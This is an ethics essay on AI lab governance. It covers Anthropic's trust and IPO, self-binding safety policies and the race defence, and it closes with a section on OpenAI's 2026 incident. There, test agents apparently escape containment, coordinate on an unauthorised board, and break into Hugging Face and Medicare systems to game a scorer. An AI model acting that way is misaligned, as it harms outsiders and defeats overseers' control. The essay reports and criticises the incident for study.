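Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as OpenAI's business. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this wasn't enough because the form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore set up a trust of five people with relevant expertise and no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust a special class of shares. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the purpose was to commit the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit. The trustees include Ben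 Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. When he was appointed, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It told investors in its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), that the trust would elect, and could remove, a majority of the directors. In principle the trust could therefore change the board, and the new board could dismiss Amodei. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a reworked news-agency report, states that the trust elects only three of the seven directors outright, while the founders and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. If this is correct, the trust can't get a majority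 against the founders' wishes.

The founders also hold a special share worth 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Ordinary investors therefore have no say in how the company is run, as the columnist Michael Hiltzik complains in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). This benefits outsiders in that investors can't vote to force the release of a risky model, but nobody can outvote the founders if they want to release one.

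The founders can also get rid of the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Requiring all seven founders to agree is a substantial protection, since any one of them could save the trust by siding with the trustees. But each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the staff own shares worth an estimated $232 billion. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with much less at stake took five days to undo their board's decision. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give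 away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but not everyone else's.

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law isn't the main obstacle to checking the company's leadership. A benefit corporation's directors could dismiss a chief executive while openly expecting shareholders to lose heavily, and still win in court if they had considered shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. The commentator nevertheless doubts that the trust will be a meaningful check in practice.

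### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, in a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. The registration document describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's may therefore weigh shareholders' interests even in decisions about safety. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the difficulty to come when the public benefit "becomes costly", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

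Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, including the risk that AI progress could outrun the company's "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also warned that it couldn't assure investors it would achieve its purpose. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that this was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

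Securities law requires such warnings so that investors can decide for themselves. Someone who reads the 93 pages and buys the shares has accepted a risk to her savings, much as Walter Reed's volunteers accepted the risk of yellow fever. She hasn't accepted the risk to humanity on anyone else's behalf, and people who never considered buying shares haven't had the chance to accept or refuse it.

### Whether a rule can bind the person who writes it

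Anthropic's policy has guided its conduct. The company reports that needing to meet its own Level 3 standard led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Similarly, people who set themselves a drinking limit often drink less, even though nobody enforces it and they could raise it at any time.

A lab leader who appeals to her safety policy is in effect telling outsiders that she may expose them to some danger because she has set limits on it. Her answer satisfies them only if the limits will hold when she would rather they didn't. Thomas Hobbes made the underlying point about rulers in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that a ruler who can repeal the laws can free himself from them whenever he likes, because "he that can bind can release".

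Hobbes's argument is too strong, because it would also mean that a parliament isn't bound by any statute it can repeal. A parliament has to obey a statute until it repeals it, and repeal takes a public vote by people whom the voters can remove. A rule that can be changed can still protect people, depending on whose agreement the change requires. Rawls's batter may campaign for a fourth strike, but he has to persuade a league in which the other teams have votes. At Anthropic, the chief executive proposes changes to the rules that limit him, a board on which he sits approves them, and the people the rules protect take no part.

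One could instead treat the 2023 pledge as a promise, which binds its maker because only the person who received it can release the maker from it. If Anthropic promised the public to pause, it couldn't withdraw the promise by announcing a new version. The company can fairly answer that it said from the start that it would update the policy. But then it promised only to follow whatever version was current, which gives outsiders little security. The company can't present the pledge as a firm assurance when it asks for trust and then treat it as a revisable plan when it changes its mind.

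Version 2.2, one of the smaller revisions, took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first put its Level 3 safeguards into effect that same month. It reasoned that the danger at Level 3 came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, so a few employees capable of stealing it made little difference. That may be correct, but we would still want someone other than the company bound by a standard to decide whether to narrow it shortly before it first applies.

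### Why professions can write their own rules

Defenders of Anthropic can point out that professions also rewrite their own rules. Lawyers wrote the code that Armani followed, and doctors wrote and revised the Declaration of Helsinki. Few people think these revisions show bad faith. Some, such as adding independent review, made the rules much better, and a profession that never revised its code would be negligent.

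Experience can be a good reason to revise a scaling policy, and this fits part of Anthropic's record. In 2023 the company was writing rules for models that didn't exist yet, and some of its guesses were poor. When it reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that testing every three months forced its staff to rush, and it extended the interval to six. The change may well have produced better tests, but it also gave the company more time between tests after it had missed a deadline, and the company itself judged that its lapses had posed minimal risk. A revision can come from experience, convenience or both, and an outsider who sees only the new text often can't tell which.

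Professions deal with this partly by separating the people who write and apply the rules from the person being judged. The term "self-regulation" is slightly misleading, because members are regulated by their profession, not by themselves. A lawyer facing a disciplinary hearing can't revise the code. Other lawyers wrote it, and most of them have nothing to gain from her case. A single company's safety policy is closer to a code of ethics that one lawyer writes for her own practice.

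Outside authority matters too. The American Bar Association is a voluntary body, and its 1969 code gained legal force because state courts, which control who may practise law, adopted or enforced it. Britain's General Medical Council has controlled doctors' registration since Parliament created it in 1858, and its members include people who aren't doctors. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its outside reviewers, who are barred from having a financial interest in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, which the Tuskegee panel did not do. But they have 30 days to comment from when they receive the report, up to a week after the board and the trust do, so the company may act before the public hears from them.

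A profession also needs somebody to decide whether a member has broken the rules. Belge didn't judge his own case. If an Anthropic employee reports a breach of the scaling policy, the company itself investigates. It has given staff several people to report to, says it will protect them from retaliation, and promises to tell the board about serious cases. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether it judged the danger correctly. The policy gives outsiders no way to file a complaint if they think Anthropic misjudged a model.

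Finally, a professional can lose her licence. In 1976 a New York court disbarred Richard Nixon for obstructing the Watergate investigation. In 2010 the General Medical Council struck off Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research had linked a childhood vaccine to autism, partly because he had subjected children to invasive tests without proper ethical approval. He could no longer practise medicine in Britain. Running an AI company takes no licence, so its leaders can't be barred from the field in this way. A board could dismiss a chief executive who ignored the safety policy, but he could then start another lab and write a new policy there.

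Laws have begun to fill some of this gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines from a company that doesn't. But the developer still writes the framework and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The state therefore mostly enforces limits that the company has chosen to keep.

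Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* that medical licensing mostly protected doctors' incomes by keeping competitors out, and disciplinary bodies have often been lenient with their members. A licensing board for lab leaders could easily end up protecting them in the same way. Even so, a professional can tell the people she affects that somebody else will hold her to her code, which a company relying on its own policy can't yet do.

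Anthropic doesn't claim that its scaling policy is enough. It writes in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate, and that auditors and standards bodies might do some of this voluntarily in the meantime. Anthropic could move in that direction without waiting for its competitors by letting its outside reviewers reject changes to the policy.

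## Racing to build AI because a rival would do it less safely

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace. Lab leaders use some version of this argument more often than any other to explain why they build a technology that they think could kill people on a huge scale. Outsiders mostly have to take a lab's word for its safety policy or mission statement. But if the race argument works, they have their own reason to want the lab in business, because they are safer with it than without it.

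### The premises

The defence has roughly four factual premises:

1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI, whether or not this lab does.
2. A careful lab at the front makes a catastrophe less likely than a careless one would.
3. A careful lab at the front also pushes its competitors to raise their standards.
4. Governments move too slowly to make everyone careful in time.

The conclusion is that a careful lab may compete even though its own models might cause a catastrophe. The argument also needs the moral premise, which its defenders seldom state, that a company may expose people to a danger without asking them as long as this lowers the total danger they face.

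In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) described a dilemma. If careful companies refuse to build AI, people miss out on its potential benefits or authoritarian states get it instead, but companies that hurry are reckless. Anthropic's middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", is to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety too. He stated the central claim most plainly in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a company run this way could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

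*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives his fullest account of why law is too slow. He compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so he feared that a detailed law would burden companies and still miss the worst risks. Anthropic therefore asked only for laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests.

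By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models, and the government could block a release. So he uses the slowness of lawmaking to explain what a lab should do in the meantime, not to argue that labs can do without laws.

### Two meanings of "someone else will"

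Applbaum separates two versions of this excuse. In one, my refusal makes no difference because somebody else would do the same thing in my place. In the other, it makes things worse because my replacement would do more harm.

William Cowper's 1788 poem "Pity for Poor Africans" mocks the no-difference version, as used by Britons who said they would oppose the slave trade if foreigners gave it up too. In the poem, a schoolboy named Tom doesn't want to help rob a poor man's orchard, but he reasons that his friends will take the apples anyway, so he may as well have some. Cowper concludes that Tom "shared in the plunder, but pitied the man". Tom may be right that the man will lose just as many apples, but he is still one of the thieves. Every boy in the gang could also make the same excuse, and then nobody would be to blame for the theft. A lab leader who says only that a competitor would release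 a similar model next month is making Tom's argument.

The claim that abstaining makes things worse is much stronger. Sanson could have said that a clumsier executioner would cause more pain. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with greater zeal. Williams thought utilitarians would find it obvious that George should accept, and that their reasoning missed something important about a person's connection to his own actions.

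Even if George should take the job, the same conclusion doesn't automatically apply to an AI lab. If he takes the post, the zealous chemist doesn't get it, and Paris likewise had only one chief executioner at a time. But when a new lab enters the race, its rivals keep building. The new lab makes people safer only if it builds powerful AI before its rivals do, or if its presence makes them behave better.

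### An example with invented numbers

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the numbers here are made up to show how the argument works. Suppose a careless rival will build powerful AI if we stay out, and that its success carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If we got there first, the risk would be 15 percent. Entering the race gives us a 30 percent chance of winning. The risk if we enter is then:

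(0.30 × 15%) + (0.70 × 30%) = 4.5% + 21% = 25.5%

So entering lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves about 360 million lives in expectation, and someone who dismissed a gain of that size to avoid doing wrong themselves would bear serious responsibility.

But a new competitor also brings money and talented people into the field, and it gives the rival a reason to hurry. Suppose that everybody now spends less time on safety, which adds 5 points to the risk whoever wins:

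(0.30 × 20%) + (0.70 × 35%) = 6% + 24.5% = 30.5%

That is slightly worse than staying out. Entry helps only if a faster race adds less danger than our chance of winning multiplied by our safety advantage, which here is 0.30 × 15, or 4.5 percentage points. A founder is likely to overrate her chance of winning and her own carefulness, and to underrate how much she speeds up the race. If our risk is really 20 percent rather than 15, the gain from entering falls from 4.5 points to 3, before we subtract the danger added by a faster race.

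The argument can still work if there is a race to the top. Because the rival still wins seven times out of ten, small improvements in its conduct lower the total risk a lot. If our example made the rival 5 points safer, the total would drop to 27 percent even with the faster race. Amodei is therefore right to emphasize raising standards so heavily, since that may be most of the justification for a lab with many competitors to exist.

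The example also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If the rival finishes a year later anyway, and the first system does nothing to stop or protect against the second, people face both risks in turn. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5 percent. A defender can reply that careful AI would help protect against careless AI, as Amodei expects. But the defence then depends on another uncertain prediction, that this protection will work and arrive in time.

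### How well the premises hold up

Amodei's main evidence that powerful AI is coming is the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power. He notes that more than a decade of results supports them. They are good evidence that companies can build such systems, but whether anyone will pay to do so depends on laws and investors. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

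The slave trade gives some support to both sides. Britain banned its own trade in 1807 without waiting for its rivals, then spent decades pressing them to stop through treaties and naval patrols. Ships under other flags continued the trade for about sixty years. Britain's withdrawal didn't end the trade, but the argument that someone else would carry it on left out what Britain might do to stop the others after it withdrew.

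People have also used the premise to justify starting new labs, and each new competitor makes the premise look more true. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit. They founded OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety. Musk also came to think OpenAI had gone wrong, and he presented xAI as a safer path. Each of the three companies is now part of the competition that the other two cite.

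Amodei's September essay weakens the premise further. He wrote it because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps to slow progress:

- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
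- Labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid such agreements.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thinks an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger. If labs can agree to slow down, then the present pace is partly their choice, and a lab leader can't treat it as outside her control when she explains why she must keep up. But agreement is far from assured. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese state newspaper described it as an attempt to hold China back.

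China is the hardest rival to bargain with, and Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks the feared "lead" is too vague to support the argument. A country might be ahead on mathematics problems and behind in robotics or factories. The important question is whether one side can do something the other can't counter, for how long, and on what scale. He also warns that a very large American lead might tempt Beijing to act before the lead became permanent. A company that cites China should therefore be able to name the capability it fears and explain how its next model would help.

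It is hard for outsiders to check whether one lab is much more careful than another. Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The example's figures of 15 and 30 percent might really be 25 and 30 percent.

Anthropic's best evidence for a race to the top is its scaling policy. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic pointed out that the policy was the first of its kind and that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety plans. But the blog post *Two Anthropics* raises the possibility that some rivals wrote similar policies because they faced similar pressure from regulators. Nobody can know what those rivals would have done without Anthropic. Rivals can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. OpenAI added its exception for a careless rival in 2025, and Anthropic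 weakened its own pledge ten months later, though this doesn't prove that either company influenced the other.

One lab's restraint doesn't always lead others to hold back. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. That was a real sacrifice and counts in favour of his sincerity, but OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. In the November essay, he concedes that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over others but "also accelerates the field", so the two effects in the invented example work against each other in practice.

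The slowness of law is the best supported of the four premises, but Congress is slow relative to the pace the labs set, and the labs also lobby. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, Anthropic successfully argued for removing a new state agency from the bill because its mandate was too vague. He had hoped the agency would recruit experts who could represent the public in dangerous decisions. Amodei replies that rigid rules written early would have targeted the wrong risks, which he says happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own policy. That worry is fair for fixed rules but less so for an agency, which can learn. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

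### The Manhattan Project and the scientist who left

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams that tried to make future AI systems controllable, then resigned. He says he sometimes imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s, joining the Manhattan Project so that Hitler wouldn't get an atomic bomb first. In the nightmare version, he then watches the bombs fall on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

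Saunders defines a race by the reasoning of the people in it. You are racing if you do something that would be bad for other people, and justify it by saying that it helps you win and that your winning is better for the world. On this definition you can be racing even if nobody speeds up in response. He doesn't trust people in this position to calculate consequences case by case, because their picture of the world may be wrong and their colleagues may have bent their judgment. He proposes eight principles that would limit the damage if they are mistaken:

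- Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority you can for dangerous decisions, and at the very least involve people without a conflict of interest.
- Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
- Have an exit strategy, with written conditions for leaving the race and a plan for doing it.
- Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
- Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing.
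- Seriously try the alternatives, starting with negotiation.
- Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
- Notice when you can't keep to these principles. Leaving is then usually the safest course.

Requiring overwhelming evidence would rule out many close calls. Saunders says that benefits worth 1.1 times the harms aren't enough. If entry in the invented example added 4 points of risk through speed rather than 5, the 4.5-point benefit would be about 1.1 times the added risk, and a lab that relied on that margin would be risking everyone's lives on the accuracy of its guesses.

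Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He left late that year, after learning that Germany had given up its attempt. He wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that his whole purpose in being there had gone. Most of the scientists who had shared his original reason stayed. Some told him they were curious to see whether the physics worked, and others wanted to end the war with Japan or feared for their careers. Rotblat spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

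His case shows how the race defence should work for someone who sincerely holds it. The permission lasted only as long as the danger from the rival. A lab leader could write down what would end hers, such as a large lead or a reliable agreement. Saunders thinks a lab could then realistically stop making models more capable and work on making the existing ones more reliable, and he doesn't expect her to close the lab.

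The history also gives reason to doubt that careful people will control what they build. Einstein signed the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, and later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing". In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before publicly offering Japan terms of surrender. The petition never reached Truman, and Saunders adds that the project's director, General Groves, looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

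The comparison has limits. The Allies were at war with a single enemy who really might have built the bomb. An AI lab faces several rivals at once, some of them nearby, and may never be sure that all of them have given up. That makes a written exit condition harder to draft but also more necessary, because without one the lab would always have a reason to race.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

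*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He didn't claim that the safety work was fake. Coxon said many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because otherwise someone less careful would. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quoted him calling this a "hubristic gamble" and reported his view that anyone who gambles like this should be far more certain that no safer path exists. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

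Anthropic didn't immediately answer reporters. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The most direct reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company believe AI could kill all humans. His personal estimate, not the company's, put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He defended Anthropic's effort but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly going to find one.

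Saunders thought that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world would probably have been too high for the first test of the atomic bomb. Hubinger's figure is more than a hundred times that. A defender can fairly answer that the two numbers measure different things. The physicists could have removed the whole risk by cancelling their test, whereas Hubinger's estimate includes the risk from other labs, which Anthropic can't remove by stopping. But this reply depends on the race defence being sound, and Hubinger's admission weakens part of that defence. If the careful lab has no plan either, it is less clear what the world gains if it wins.

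Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing about Coxon in the Indian Express, described the result as a race in which each company can believe it is acting responsibly even though the race as a whole is irresponsible.

### Whether a sound version would be a role permission

If the factual premises are all true and a lab does lower the risk for everyone by competing, its leaders would have a strong justification. They wouldn't be sacrificing some people to save others, since the same people who face a 15 percent risk from the lab would otherwise face a 30 percent risk from the rival. An outsider who thought it over might well accept the lower risk, which would partly meet the condition of reflective acceptability.

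But the justification wouldn't come from leading a lab. A retired chip magnate with enough money, staff and computers could make the same argument on the day she founded a company, or without founding one. Only a few people in the world could make it because few are able to compete at this level, not because they hold an office. If only one person on a beach can swim well enough to reach a drowning child, she should go in because of her skill, and nobody needs to have appointed her.

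Armani's role let him leave the parents' grief out of his decision, but someone who relies on the race defence has to keep weighing the risks, because her entire case depends on their balance. She has to reassess it whenever a rival becomes more careful or her own tests go badly, and each step she takes has to help enough to justify its danger. The defence might cover training a model that keeps a careful lab near the front, but it wouldn't cover hiding an accident to protect a share sale or releasing a risky product merely because it would sell.

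Saunders suggests asking what rule would be good for everyone in a similar situation. "Anyone who believes she is more careful than the others may enter" is a poor rule, because nearly every founder believes this about herself. If three careful founders enter and each adds 5 percentage points of risk by speeding up the race, they add 15 points in total. Even if one of them wins, the risk is 30 percent, the same as if they had all stayed out.

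A public authority could change this by deciding who may compete and on what terms. The Manhattan Project's scientists had something closer to a role permission than lab leaders do, because they worked for an elected government at war. Saunders points out, though, that Congress mostly didn't know about the project. Karpf objects to leaving the decision about pace with Amodei, whose company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote in June that AI may soon be too powerful for society to entrust fully to either companies or governments. His offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic would give the public some of the facts needed to check his calculation, but it would not let the public vote on whether to take the risk.

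## The Hugging Face break-in and what lab leaders owe outsiders

The race defence concerns disasters that haven't happened. The harm OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 was much smaller, but it had actual victims, and OpenAI's leaders had to answer to them.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision, and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

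Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Early reports suggested that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, but the investigators thought the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score.

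Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the discovery from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

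In August OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its September post about its next model. Hindustan Times reported in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it wouldn't resume until it had added safeguards.

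Another case began before the attack, in June, when OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The main site involved was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government in September. At a hearing in October, the company called its response "not good enough".

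### What the leaders could claim

Lab leaders can reasonably start by arguing that someone has to find out whether a model can break into computers before the public gets it, and that outsiders would have more reason to complain about a lab that didn't check. The harm was unintended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

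But nobody at Hugging Face or Medicare had agreed to take part. Companies often hire security testers to attack their systems, and this is permissible because the owner consents, usually to tests of specified machines. A tester who entered another company's servers couldn't justify it by pointing to his job.

It is easy to confuse three defences that a lab leader might offer:

- **A permission to run a risk** means that it wasn't wrong to do something that might harm others. A licensed driver has this permission when she drives carefully past a school.
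- **A permission to cause the harm** means that it wasn't wrong to do the harm itself, even knowingly. Firefighters may knock down a house to stop a fire from reaching the next street.
- **An excuse** concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the person is fully to blame. A nurse has an excuse if she gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the last defence from the other two in a 1956 lecture, *A Plea for Excuses*. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility.

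OpenAI doesn't claim that it was entitled to break into Hugging Face, so its leaders need either an excuse or a permission to run the risk of a break-in. Permission to run a risk depends on the precautions taken. An otherwise careful driver has no such permission if she knows her brakes are failing, even if she gets home without hitting anyone.

OpenAI's leaders had some evidence that their safeguards were failing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. It concluded in its technical report that the guardrails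 on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

A defender can reply that a lab has to turn some safeguards down in a test like this, or it learns only how good the safeguards are. That is a good reason to let a model attempt the attack, but not to go without an alarm that alerts staff when the attack gets outside the lab's systems. So by July, OpenAI was probably morally permitted to test these models somewhere, but not in the way it was testing them.

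The leaders might instead say that they were taken by surprise, which would be an excuse. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave this some support when he called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called it "entirely foreseeable" when he sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He pointed out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also alleged that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions during testing when it lost control of agents. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and only incidents that OpenAI knew about before the Hugging Face attack could have served as a warning.

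OpenAI couldn't have learned from the Medicare access, since it didn't discover the access until August. That is only a partial excuse, because a company that tests systems able to break into other people's computers has a duty to notice when they do.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied to Bonta that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his two tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most of his competitors' tugs had none either, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry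 can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Lab leaders also have less reason to be surprised by a problem that every lab knows about.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to expose weaknesses in network security. He misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it disabled computers across the United States. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove he had intended the damage. OpenAI's conduct is easier to defend than his because it tried to keep its agents contained. But a student who had done the same at home could offer that defence too, so it doesn't depend on leading a lab.

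### Duties that remain when the risk was permitted

If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had escaped anyway, its leaders would have done nothing wrong in running the test, but they might still have owed Hugging Face something.

In November 1905, a violent storm struck while a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and it damaged the dock. Minnesota's supreme court agreed that the crew had acted prudently and that sailing would have been reckless. It still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because he had saved his property at the expense of someone else's. He was permitted to cause the harm but had a duty to pay for it.

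In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), English law reached a similar result for risks. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him responsible because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. A lab that runs dangerous agents for its own purposes seems to be in a very similar position.

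Public roles sometimes permit harm without compensation. In 2015 police in a Denver suburb wrecked Leo Lech's house while trying to arrest an armed shoplifter who had hidden in it. The city offered him $5,000, and a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution didn't entitle him to more. A lab leader could cite this case, but the ruling settled only what the Constitution requires, and it seems unfair that one householder should bear the cost of an arrest that benefited the whole town. Even if that's acceptable for a police force, a company that keeps the profits from its tests has a much weaker claim to leave the costs with others.

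Compensation is of little use to people who don't know they've been harmed. Since 2014, hospitals in England have had a legal duty of candour. When something has gone seriously wrong in a patient's care, they must tell her as soon as reasonably practicable and apologise, whether or not anyone was at fault. The case for telling people is even stronger when a lab's agents have entered somebody's computers, because the owner may need to change passwords and check for other intruders.

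Lab leaders may also claim a permission to withhold information. A lab has good reasons not to publish details that would help criminals repeat an attack, but those reasons don't justify hiding the attack from its victim. Armani kept his secret for a client who had a right to a defence, but no lab has a client of that kind. In the Medicare case, the Australian government depended entirely on OpenAI to tell it. A delay from August to September might be reasonable if the company needed the time to confirm what had happened, but the company's own assessment of its response makes that hard to argue.

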